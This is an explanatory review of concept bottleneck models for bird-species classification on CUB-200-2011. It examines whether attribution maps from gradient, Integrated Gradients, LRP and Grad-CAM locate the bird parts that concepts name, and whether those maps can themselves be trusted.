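# Named bird parts and the image regions classifiers use: what explanations of bird-image models show

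## What does it mean for a bird classifier to explain itself by parts?

A bird classifier takes a photograph and outputs the name of a species. Most are neural networks, whose internal numbers mean little to people. Some researchers therefore build classifiers that also output a list of visible properties, such as "wing colour: black" or "bill shape: cone", most of which belong to a particular part of the bird. Birdwatchers identify birds by the same sort of list, so a reader will naturally take it as the reason for the species name. In this field, a *concept* is a property of this kind that people have named and the network learns to predict. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) first predicts the concepts from the photograph and then predicts the species from the concepts alone.

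Leg colour is one such property, and a CBM may output "leg colour: black" for a bird whose legs are black. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) took photographs for which two CBMs had predicted the concepts correctly. They then computed attribution maps for leg colour, which mark how much each region of an image is supposed to have contributed to the output. They used three different methods, and none of the maps marked the leg. As far as the maps can show, the networks predicted leg colour correctly without using the legs.

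That last step is less secure than it looks, because it involves three regions that are easy to mistake for one. The *named part* is what the concept's words refer to, which for "leg colour: black" is the leg. The *used region* is the part of the photograph where changing the pixels would change the network's number. The *displayed region* is what an explanation marks for the reader. In work on CBMs, it usually comes from an attribution map, which is calculated separately and has its own assumptions. Prototype networks, a different design, display patches of training photographs instead.

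The leg-colour maps compare a displayed region with a named part. Concluding from them that the network used something other than the leg requires assuming that the displayed region is the one the network used. Margeloiu and colleagues were unsure of this, and thought that existing methods might be ill-equipped for concept bottlenecks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who devised one of the three methods, had reported a similar difficulty earlier in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a faulty network from a faulty attribution method. For the same reason, a map that highlights the leg does not prove that the leg drove the output.

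A user of such a classifier presumably wants the image region it uses to match the part named in its explanation. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, call a concept score visually grounded when it rests on evidence that a person would recognise in the image as that concept. A region that predicts the concept only because the two occur together in the training photographs is a *proxy*. Accuracy figures do not reveal proxies, because a proxy can give the right answer very often.

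### The photographs and their labels

Most of the research uses a single collection of photographs, CUB-200-2011, or CUB for short. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe gathering pictures through Flickr's image search and having several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, check each one. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 for most species.

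Workers then answered 28 questions about each bird, such as its belly colour or bill shape. The possible answers make up 312 yes-or-no attributes, 15 of them for belly colour alone. Wah and colleagues took the vocabulary from an online tool for identifying birds, so people do use these attributes. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) counts 293 attributes that concern a particular part and 19 that concern the size or shape of the whole bird. The tail has the most, with 40, and the wing has 39.

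CUB also records where the parts are. Five workers per photograph clicked on 15 parts: the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, and the left and right eye, leg and wing. The median of the five clicks became the part's *keypoint*, a single pixel labelled with whether the part is visible. CUB doesn't outline the parts, so anyone checking whether a region is "on the wing" has to choose how far from the wing's keypoint it can be. Some attributes also fit the keypoints poorly. "Underparts colour", for example, has no keypoint of its own, so a researcher has to decide which one to assign it to.

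The attribute labels are rougher than the part positions. Each photograph's *image-level labels* come from one worker with no expertise in birds, who rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite). In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found these labels too noisy to train on, because one worker might choose a red belly and another a rufous one for the same species. They used *class-level labels* instead, set by majority vote within each species. If a species has 60 photographs and the workers ticked "black wing" for 35 of them, all 60 get that label, including the 25 for which the worker had not ticked it.

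After the vote, Koh and colleagues kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which cut the 312 to 112. Nearly all later work uses these 112 concepts. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) lists the remaining concepts, as used in its own models. Three describe leg colour: grey, black and buff, so a species with orange legs has a zero for each.

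Class-level labels remove much of the noise, but they no longer depend on what is visible in a given photograph. A heron standing in deep water still has a leg-colour label, even though its legs are hidden. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph whose class-level labels include a leg colour and a size that nobody could judge from the image. Furby and colleagues point out that male and female mallards share one set of labels, although they look quite different. Koh and colleagues knew of such exceptions and thought the approximation mostly true for CUB, though class-level and image-level labels disagree on nearly one in five image–concept pairs.

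Caltech warns on its download page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the much larger collection on which most image networks are first trained. A network that starts from ImageNet may therefore have already trained on some of CUB's test photographs.

### From photograph to concepts to species

Koh and colleagues write a CBM as $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the photograph, a list of 268,203 numbers (299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel). The function $g$ turns the photograph into 112 *concept scores*, one for each concept, and $f$ turns the concept scores into 200 species scores. In their version for birds, $g$ is Inception-v3, a standard image network that they trained further on CUB, and $f$ is a single linear layer. Each species score is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant, so anyone can see how much "black wing" added to the score for a given species.

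A raw concept score $s$ can be any number. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts it into a probability, so a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. Because $f$ receives only the concept outputs, a user can change one by hand and let $f$ recompute the species. This is called an *intervention*, and it is much of the design's appeal. For example, a birdwatcher who can see that the wing is brown can correct the model's "black" and get a better answer.

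Training needs two measures of error, $L_{C_j}$ for concept $j$ and $L_Y$ for the species. For photograph $i$, the true concepts are $c^{(i)}$ and the true species is $y^{(i)}$. Koh and colleagues combine these errors in three ways.

*Independent* training fits the two functions separately, and $f$ learns from the true concepts:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});c_j^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)});y^{(i)}\big)$$

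With class-level labels, $f$ receives at most 200 different inputs during this training, one per species. It receives predicted concepts only after training.

*Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way, then freezes it and fits $f$ to its predictions:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)}));y^{(i)}\big)$$

This lets $f$ adjust to the mistakes that $g$ tends to make.

*Joint* training fits both at once:

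$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}));y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept error counts towards the total error. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier trained without concepts, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda=0.01$ for CUB. At that setting, a change that raises the summed concept error by 1 still lowers the total if it reduces the species error by more than 0.01. Joint training can therefore shift the concept scores towards whatever helps identify the species.

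None of these formulas contains a keypoint. The concept error compares a number with a label, regardless of where in the photograph the number came from. Ramachandram gives the example of a throat-colour score that draws on a patch of wing. If the patch predicts the throat label well enough, training does not penalize the model for using it.

### How a network pools an image

Before computing concept scores, the network represents the photograph as a grid of cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, and each position in that list is a *channel*, which responds to some pattern the network has learned. Inception-v3 ends with a grid of 8 by 8 cells. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard layout, in which the network averages each channel over all the cells, a step called *average pooling*, and computes the concept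 scores from these averages.

A 2 by 2 grid is enough to show the effect of average pooling. Its cells cover the head, back, belly and legs, and one channel responds to dark colour. In photograph A the legs are dark, so the channel has the value 8 in the leg cell and 0 in the other three. In photograph B the legs are pale and the head is dark, so the 8 is in the head cell. The average is 2 in both cases. If the raw score for "leg colour: black" is 1.5 times this average minus 1, both photographs get a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, even though the legs in B are pale. The steps after pooling receive only the average, so they cannot distinguish the two photographs.

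Pooling can cause this confusion but does not always do so. A real network has many channels, and some may respond only to dark legs, in which case their averages do carry information about the legs.

Cells also overlap in what they take in. The *receptive field* of a cell is the part of the photograph that can influence it, and it is usually far larger than the square of image that the cell sits over. A typical layer computes each new value from a block of 3 by 3 neighbouring values in the layer below. After one such layer a value depends on a square 3 pixels wide, and after two layers on a square 5 pixels wide. Many networks then halve the resolution by merging blocks of 2 by 2, which brings the width to 6. From there neighbouring values are two pixels apart, so each further 3-by-3 layer adds 4 pixels, and two of them bring the width to 14. In general, if $r$ is the current width and $j$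 is the spacing in pixels between neighbouring values, a layer with blocks of $k$ by $k$ produces a width of

$$r+(k-1)\,j$$

Each halving of the grid doubles the spacing between cells, so the receptive field widens quickly. Saralajew and colleagues note that the usual networks end with receptive fields that cover most or all of the image. A cell over the legs can then hold information about the head. Some networks are designed to prevent this, such as BagNet, which Saralajew and colleagues use for comparison. It limits every cell to a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The largest patch covers about 1.2 per cent of a 299 by 299 pixel photograph.

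### Four ways to compute an attribution map

An attribution method takes one photograph and one output of the network and assigns a number to every pixel or cell. Researchers developed most of these methods to explain class scores, such as the score for "dog", but also apply them unchanged to the concept scores in CBMs.

The simplest is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the case of a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight tells how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given photograph a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score $s$ with respect to the pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, of which they keep the largest derivative in absolute size:

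$$M_{ij}=\max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. The map marks the pixels where a tiny change would move the score most, which may not be the pixels that produced the score. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-input network, $F(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though only the input could have raised the output to 1.

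Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the photograph $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, often an all-black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from one to the other:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum of 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods. The choice of baseline matters particularly for birds, because with a black baseline the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for a perfectly black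 pixel, so such a pixel on a black leg gets no attribution even if the output depends entirely on it. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their wing-pattern maps.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is the work of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the score at the output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among the units $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

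$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so under this basic rule the relevance of the pixels adds up to the score. If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, the inputs receive relevance of 3 and −1. If they contributed 3 and −2.9, they would receive 60 and −58, because the sum in the denominator is only 0.1. A variant, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to limit such large values, but loses a little relevance at each step. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. With alpha at 1 and beta at 0, the positive input in the example receives all of the unit's relevance. Users of LRP mix these rules, and a different mixture would give a somewhat different map of the same network. Furby and colleagues applied the alpha-beta rule to the seven layers nearest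 the image, the epsilon rule to the next six and the basic rule to the last three.

Grad-CAM, from the paper *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on the network's grid of cells and leaves the pixels aside. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets out the steps. One computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every channel, usually in the last convolutional layer, and averages the gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel. One then adds up the channels according to their weights and sets negative totals to zero. With $A^k_{uv}$ for the value of channel $k$ in cell $(u,v)$ and $N$ for the number of cells:

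$$w_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad M_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

Enlarging the result to the size of the photograph produces a soft-edged blob. Each cell of an 8-by-8 grid covers a square about 37 pixels wide, which is larger than many birds' eyes or feet.

Grad-CAM uses the grid before pooling, so it can distinguish the two photographs in the 2-by-2 example. The score there is 1.5 times the average of four cells, so the gradient is 0.375 for every cell. Multiplying the gradient by the cell values gives 3 for the leg cell in photograph A, 3 for the head cell in photograph B, and 0 everywhere else. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compute their maps in much the same way, by weighting the channels before pooling with the vector that represents a concept. But these maps locate cells,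 and enlarging them to fit the photograph assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. When the receptive field spans the whole bird, a bright patch over the legs may come from pixels on the head.

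## Where do attribution maps point when the model names a part?

Since 2021, researchers have compared attribution maps with the parts named in concepts. They first examined a handful of photographs and later counted hits and misses over much of CUB. In most of these counts, the maps miss the named part more often than they hit it. How bad that is depends on how often a random guess would hit the part, which researchers rarely calculate in their papers.

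### Whole birds and missing legs

Besides leg colour, Margeloiu and colleagues drew maps for bill shape and wing pattern. They compared a jointly trained CBM with an independently trained one, using the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many copies of a photograph, each with random noise added. For wing pattern, they drew one map each for "solid", "spotted" and "striped", and a fourth that averaged the three.

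In both models, the wing-pattern maps covered the entire bird, including the wing, so each network may have used the wing along with the rest of the bird. This is a smaller mismatch than in the leg-colour maps, which left out the leg.

The independent model's concept scores receive no training signal from the species error, but its maps looked much like the joint model's. The effect of joint training on the concept scores therefore can't fully explain where the maps point.

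All the photographs came from the networks' training set. The paper also shows only a few examples and doesn't count how often a map misses the named part.

### The eye, and a distance in pixels

Furby and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with LRP maps and four CBMs built on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Their best models predicted 96.85 per cent of the concepts correctly. Most concepts are absent from any given bird, which makes a high score easier to reach. For one Baltimore oriole, the independent model predicted that 24 of the 112 concepts were present, so always answering "absent" would have matched its predictions for 79 per cent of the concepts. Still, the models clearly predicted concepts well.

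The maps didn't distinguish between the concepts. Relevance generally covered the whole bird, as in the earlier maps. For a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the independent model gave "crown colour: brown" a probability of 0.9973 and "wing shape: pointed" 0.9980, and the two maps looked alike. Furby and colleagues thought the model had probably learned one set of image features and used it for both concepts.

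Within the bird, Furby and colleagues saw strong relevance most often at the eye, though they judged this by inspecting maps and didn't count how often it held. The relevance could be positive, raising the score, or negative, lowering it. On a photograph of an elegant tern, one model correctly predicted white underparts and rejected a spotted wing. Regions with positive relevance for one concept tended to have negative relevance for the other. A cue to the species would behave this way, since it would count for every concept the species has and against those it lacks.

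A few maps did mark the right part. One model's map for "bill shape: dagger" fell on the tern's bill, but the same region was also relevant to other concepts on the same photograph, so the map alone doesn't show that the model judged the bill shape from the bill. In a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, the bill isn't visible, so no map could have marked it. The models still predicted a bill shorter than the head, which is true of the species.

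To measure this, Furby and colleagues adapted a test called the pointing game, which checks whether the most relevant point of a map lies inside the object's outline. CUB has no outlines of parts, so their version, the *distance pointing game*, measures the distance from that point to the part's keypoint, averaged over the validation photographs. With LRP, the average was around 100 pixels in images of 299 by 299 pixels. The plain gradient did about as well, and Integrated Gradients was about a third worse.

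Two points placed at random in a square of that size are on average 0.521 times its side apart, or 156 pixels. The maps do better than that, but this is weak evidence that they locate the named part, because almost any map of a bird classifier will peak somewhere on the bird. If the bird fills a square 200 pixels wide, two random points on it are on average about 104 pixels apart. A map that always peaked at the exact centre of the image would average 114 pixels from parts scattered evenly over the picture, and less if the parts cluster near the middle, as they do in most bird photographs. An average of 100 pixels is therefore roughly what we would expect if the maps peaked on the bird but at a spot unrelated to the part.

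All three methods explained the same independent model, so the extra third for Integrated Gradients must come from the method. This is one reason to doubt the maps themselves.

### A score for eight networks

Huang and colleagues objected in 2024 that the earlier studies had relied on example pictures or on a simple measure applied to one network. Their *concept trustworthiness score* uses a stricter definition of a hit, and they computed it for several kinds of CBM on eight networks.

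They first crop each photograph to the bird and resize the crops to a common size, so that a small bird doesn't put all its parts within a few pixels of each other. For each concept on each photograph, they compute a map, enlarge it to the size of the photograph and find its highest point. They then draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around that point and count a hit if the box contains the marked position of the part. If $n_c$ photographs have concept $c$ and $h_c$ of them are hits, the score over $C$ concepts is

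$$S=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{h_c}{n_c}$$

If 40 photographs have a grey forehead and the box contains the forehead in 10 of them, that concept scores 25 per cent. The final score is the average over all concepts that belong to a part.

The low average scores don't quite support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that most concepts in a standard CBM are untrustworthy. A score of 25 per cent could mean that every concept hits in a quarter of its photographs, or that a quarter of the concepts always hit and the rest never do.

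Besides standard CBMs, Huang and colleagues tested three variants. A *hard CBM* passes only yes-or-no concept values to the species layer. A *label-free CBM* uses no human concept labels. Instead, a language model generates the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, estimates which are present. A *post-hoc CBM* starts from a trained classifier and finds, for each concept, a direction in the classifier's pooled channel values. They made the maps for all four kinds with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, because it gave the best results of the methods they tried.

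Five of the eight networks are convolutional. The other three are *transformers*, which split the image into patches and combine information across them over successive layers. The ranges below are trustworthiness scores in per cent.

| Kind of CBM | Five convolutional networks | Three transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.9–26.2 | 11.7–13.7 |
| Hard | 20.6–28.1 | 10.4–15.8 |
| Label-free | 28.1–32.3 | 12.0–18.4 |
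| Post-hoc | 34.1–46.4 | 10.7–16.2 |

What a random peak would score depends on the size of the image, which the main text of the paper doesn't give. The usual size for these networks is 224 by 224 pixels. For a hit, the peak has to be within 45 pixels of the keypoint both horizontally and vertically. If both points fall at random in the square, the probability is

$$\Big[1-\Big(1-\tfrac{45}{224}\Big)^2\Big]^2\approx 0.13$$

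If the parts were spread evenly, a peak fixed at the centre of a 224-pixel image would score 16 per cent. At 299 pixels, the score would be about 8 per cent.

Assuming 224 pixels, the standard CBMs on transformers score no better than chance. Those on convolutional networks score between 1.4 and 2 times chance, so their maps carry a little information about where the part is. The result for transformers is harder to interpret because the patches exchange so much information. A peak over one patch may be a poor guide to which pixels mattered, and a chance-level score may be due to the map as much as to the model.

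High species accuracy did not imply a high trustworthiness score. Among the standard CBMs, the one built on a transformer called Swin-S had the lowest trustworthiness score but the highest species accuracy, at 81.5 per cent.

Huang and colleagues suspected that average pooling was the cause, and their own model without pooling scored higher. But pooling can't be the only cause, because post-hoc CBMs also work from pooled features, and on ResNet152, a convolutional network, the post-hoc CBM scored 40.1 per cent against 18.9 for the standard CBM.

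### Concepts that are not in the picture

Post-hoc CBMs did best in that comparison, but Aysel and colleagues examined one more closely in 2025 and found it poor. They started with ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, already trained on CUB. For each concept, they took 100 photographs with the concept and 100 without it, and found the direction in the network's pooled features that best separates the two groups. The new model identified 59.1 per cent of the birds correctly, while the original classifier identified 75.4 per cent.

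The first test was whether the concepts that mattered most to a prediction were present in the photograph. The importance of concept $j$ for species $k$ is $\theta_{jk}\hat u_j$, where $\hat u_j$ is the concept's value on the photograph and $\theta_{jk}$ is its weight in the species layer. The *concept existence metric* is the share of the most important concepts that appear in the photograph's concept labels. Over the whole test set, this share was only 49.3 per cent for the most important concept and 41.2 per cent for the top five. For correctly identified birds, the most important concept was in the labels 55.4 per cent of the time. For an American redstart with a plainly black throat, the most important concept was "white throat".

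These figures are better than chance, which would be about one in five if the oriole with 24 concepts is typical. They may also overstate the fault, because a concept with a negative value and a negative weight has a positive product, so an absent concept can rank high when its absence favours the species. For example, the lack of a white throat is a sensible reason to call a bird a redstart, but a user who sees only "white throat" in the list will think the bird has one. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by value alone, the top concept was present 84.3 per cent of the time.

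The *concept location metric* tests the attribution maps. For a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM), these maps are more direct than Grad-CAM is for most networks, because the average of a map's cells equals the concept's value up to a constant factor. They still don't show which pixels influenced each cell.

Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to 12 body parts. They kept the brightest region of each map, covering a fixed share of the image, and checked whether it contained the part's keypoint. The fixed share determines the chance rate, since a region that covers a twelfth of the image contains a random point one time in twelve. The figures are percentages for the top-ranked concept of each photograph.

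| Share of the image kept | Chance | Ranked by importance | Ranked by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| 3/12 | 25 | 33.4 | 39.2 |
| 6/12 | 50 | 59.0 | 54.5 |

Even the brightest half of the map missed the part's keypoint 41 per cent of the time. Half an image can easily contain a whole bird, so in many photographs a map that simply highlighted the bird would do better. The maps must therefore often be brighter over the background, or over a different part of a large bird, than over the part the concept names. In one example, the map for "blue crown" was brightest around the leg.

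Absent concepts seem to explain little of why these scores are low. The ranking by value contains far fewer of them, yet its location scores are only slightly higher at the two smaller areas and are lower at the largest. Absent concepts could still affect the scores, because it is unclear where a map for "white throat" should point on a bird whose throat is black, and it might reasonably point to white feathers elsewhere.

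These results are compatible with the 34.1 per cent that Huang and colleagues found for a post-hoc CBM on the same type of network. Their box covers 16 per cent of a 224-pixel image, about twice the smallest area here, and they tested all part concepts, not just the top-ranked ones, on cropped birds. Their result is about 2.6 times chance, and the result here is about 1.6 times chance. Aysel and colleagues called their matching of concepts to keypoints a "best guess" and thought it debatable whether the maps capture a concept's location.

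### Measurements since mid-2025

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the highest hit rates for existing models. They tested two label-free CBMs on 300 CUB photographs on which they had marked the parts with points and boxes. They made the maps with Grad-CAM and kept every pixel at least half as bright as the brightest. The resulting region contained the part's point 65.3 per cent of the time for LfCBM, the original label-free model, and 53.8 per cent for VLG-CBM, a newer one. On all of CUB, using the dataset's own human-annotated concepts and keypoints, the figures were 59.8 and 51.2 per cent.

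These scores are about twice those that Huang and colleagues found for label-free CBMs, but the two measures aren't comparable. The region in this test can be any size, so there is no fixed chance level, and a map that lit up the whole bird evenly would score close to 100 per cent. Jeon and colleagues therefore also measured *intersection over union*, the area shared by the bright region and the part's box divided by the total area they cover. It was 28.3 per cent for LfCBM and 22.7 per cent for VLG-CBM. Two boxes of equal size would score 28.3 per cent if 44 per cent of each overlapped the other.

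VLG-CBM was worse than LfCBM at locating concepts, even though it uses an object detector to find them in the training photographs. The detector's boxes serve only to decide whether a concept is present, and training does not require the concept score to come from inside the box. VLG-CBM was better at naming concepts that were present. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, classified 68 per cent of VLG-CBM's most influential concepts as present in the photograph, compared with 45 per cent of LfCBM's.

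The same problem appears beyond birds. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs of ten everyday categories, such as planes, with 18 outlined attributes. The Grad-CAM maps of post-hoc CBMs had an intersection over union with the outlines of 6.2 per cent on a convolutional network and 4.7 per cent on a transformer, and only 22 and 14 per cent of the highlighted area, respectively, lay inside the outline. For a third model, which adapts CLIP to match concepts better, the intersection over union was 17.1 per cent, and 39 per cent of the highlighted area lay inside the outline. Zhang and colleagues multiplied all these figures by each model's accuracy on the categories, which lowers them a little. They also ran their models on CUB, but did not compare those maps with the positions of the parts.

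Two later papers give baseline figures for CUB, measured before their models were improved. Ramachandram's model has a separate attention map for each of 12 parts, a set of weights that determines which cells the model draws on. Without training on part positions, these maps had a pointing accuracy of 8.0 per cent. Because the model uses the maps in its own computation, the low figure can't come from a poor attribution method. But it may partly reflect arbitrary names, since without such training nothing ties the "wing" map to the wing. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (November 2026) reports a score of 17.8 on CUB for its model before any training on regions, the lowest of six datasets. The measure, CTS, is probably Huang and colleagues' concept trustworthiness score. If so, the result falls within the range they found for standard CBMs.

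None of these scores records where a map's peak fell when it missed the named part. For "wing colour: black", a peak on the eye and a peak on a branch both count as misses. Furby and colleagues' remark about the eye is therefore almost the only evidence from maps about which region they point to instead of the named part. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues measured a strong bias towards the head, but they used a network that needs no attribution maps.

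## Can the attribution maps themselves be trusted?

When the map for "wing colour: black" misses the wing, the network may have ignored the wing, or the map may be wrong. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledged that their own maps might be wrong. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a way to find out what the network used without relying on the map.

### Closeness to the named part

Furby and colleagues found that the peaks of Integrated Gradients were about a third farther from the named part than those of LRP, and they credited LRP with filtering out noise. But a peak near the named part is a sign of a good method only if the network used that part. The maps were supposed to establish whether it did, so using this distance to rank the methods is circular.

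Suppose a network predicts wing colour from the eye, which is 100 pixels from the wing's keypoint. A perfect attribution method peaks on the eye, so its distance from the keypoint is 100. A useless method that always peaks in the middle of the bird, 50 pixels from the keypoint, ranks higher. If the network had used the wing, the perfect method would have had a distance of 0 and ranked higher.

The extra third could also come from scattered specks in the Integrated Gradients maps. The method assigns values pixel by pixel, so its highest value can be an isolated speck, and scattered specks are on average farther from every part, including the eye. Furby and colleagues smoothed these maps with random noise and also looked at only the shortest tenth of the distances, and LRP still did better. That makes specks a less likely explanation but doesn't remove the circularity. Zhou, Booth and colleagues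 (2021) argue more generally in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that agreement with human expectations shows only that a map is plausible.

Comparing several models with one method has a related weakness, because the method may be more accurate on some models than on others. Jeon and colleagues, for example, judged older label-free CBMs and their own model by where the Grad-CAM maps fell. To check how much the choice of method matters, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, ranked six concept models on CUB by the share of positive attribution that fell inside the annotated region, using three attribution methods in turn. The rank correlations between the three pairs of rankings were 0.54, −0.03 and −0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only six models, even 0.54 could easily arise by chance.

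So a claim that one CBM locates its concepts better than another may not hold under a different attribution method. The finding that CBMs in general locate concepts poorly is more robust, and Alshami and colleagues argue that it is not an artefact of any single method. But all three methods work backwards from the score, so they could share a fault.

### Networks with a planted cue

Zhou and colleagues avoided this circularity by training networks whose cue they knew. They used CUB to find pairs of species that a network often confused, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. For each pair, they assigned new labels at random, so that nothing about the bird could predict the label. They then altered every photograph that had one of the two labels. The five kinds of alteration were blurring the outer part of the picture, darkening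 its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and printing a watermark. A network could then reliably exceed 50 per cent accuracy only by detecting the alteration.

They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 per cent of them reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent. For these, they measured how much of the attribution fell on the region $R$ that the alteration could affect, with $s_i$ for the attribution of pixel $i$:

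$$\mathrm{Attr}(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

A correct map should score close to 100 per cent whatever the size of the region, while a random map scores the percentage of the image that the region covers.

The five methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides different combinations of image patches and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, with pixels as the players. None of the five consistently came close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent on regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, about halfway between a random map and a perfect one. The other 31 per cent of its attribution fell on pixels that contained no information about the label.

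The results also varied with the kind of alteration. Maps often found a watermark that was present but did worse when the network's answer depended on the watermark being absent. This matters for concept maps because most concepts are absent from any given bird. The maps should also have shifted towards the altered region as a network's accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP maps did so consistently, and only for watermarks. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people most need help with the cues they would overlook.

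Some of that stray attribution may be accurate. The network's high accuracy shows which pixels it needed, but its score can still vary slightly with the plumage without changing any answers, and a gradient map would correctly show this. Zhou and colleagues also tested class scores and artificial cues, so their percentages don't apply directly to a concept such as leg colour.

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, got a more favourable result with a looser design. They pasted a ball into every cat photograph and none of the dog photographs, then trained two types of network on them. With Grad-CAM, Score-CAM (a variant that doesn't use gradients), Integrated Gradients and LRP, the share of attribution on the cat fell from 70–90 per cent in ordinary networks to 20–50 per cent in those trained with the ball. The share on the ball rose from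 5–10 per cent to 30–80 per cent, so all four methods detected the change of cue. But the networks could still use the animals' appearance, and one classified 74 per cent of photographs correctly without any balls, so the exact share of attribution the ball should have received is unknown.

Grad-CAM placed much of its attribution inside the marked boxes, but its strongest pixels often lay outside them. Huang and colleagues' trustworthiness score uses only the strongest point of a Grad-CAM++ map, so some of its misses could have the same cause.

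The dog photographs suggest that a map can look right and still be misleading. In the networks trained with balls in some photographs, the maps for "dog" still fell mostly on the dog. Schaaf and colleagues then replaced the squares ranked most relevant with random pixels, one after another. For cats, this lowered one network's output by an average of 0.72 with squares ranked by Integrated Gradients and 0.67 with squares ranked by LRP. For dogs, the average drop was 0.00 with both methods. The network had apparently learned to output "dog" whenever there was no ball, so the animal marked by the maps had little effect on the result. A map that falls on a bird's wing could be misleading in the same way.

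### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A less demanding test, which needs no planted cue, is to replace a network's weights with random numbers. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps before and after this replacement. They also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from properly trained networks. They suspected that some methods were behaving like edge detectors, which outline the objects in a photograph without using a network. Such an outline can look like a convincing explanation.

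Only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM fully passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that for some of the other methods, a numerical measure showed a change where the two maps looked nearly the same to the eye.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a bird's outline remains visible in maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, however many layers are random. The outline probably comes from the photograph, since its pixel values are part of the product. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the photograph, after subtracting the baseline. Margeloiu and colleagues used this method for the maps in which they saw "wing pattern" spread over the whole bird, so part of that bird shape may also come from the photograph.

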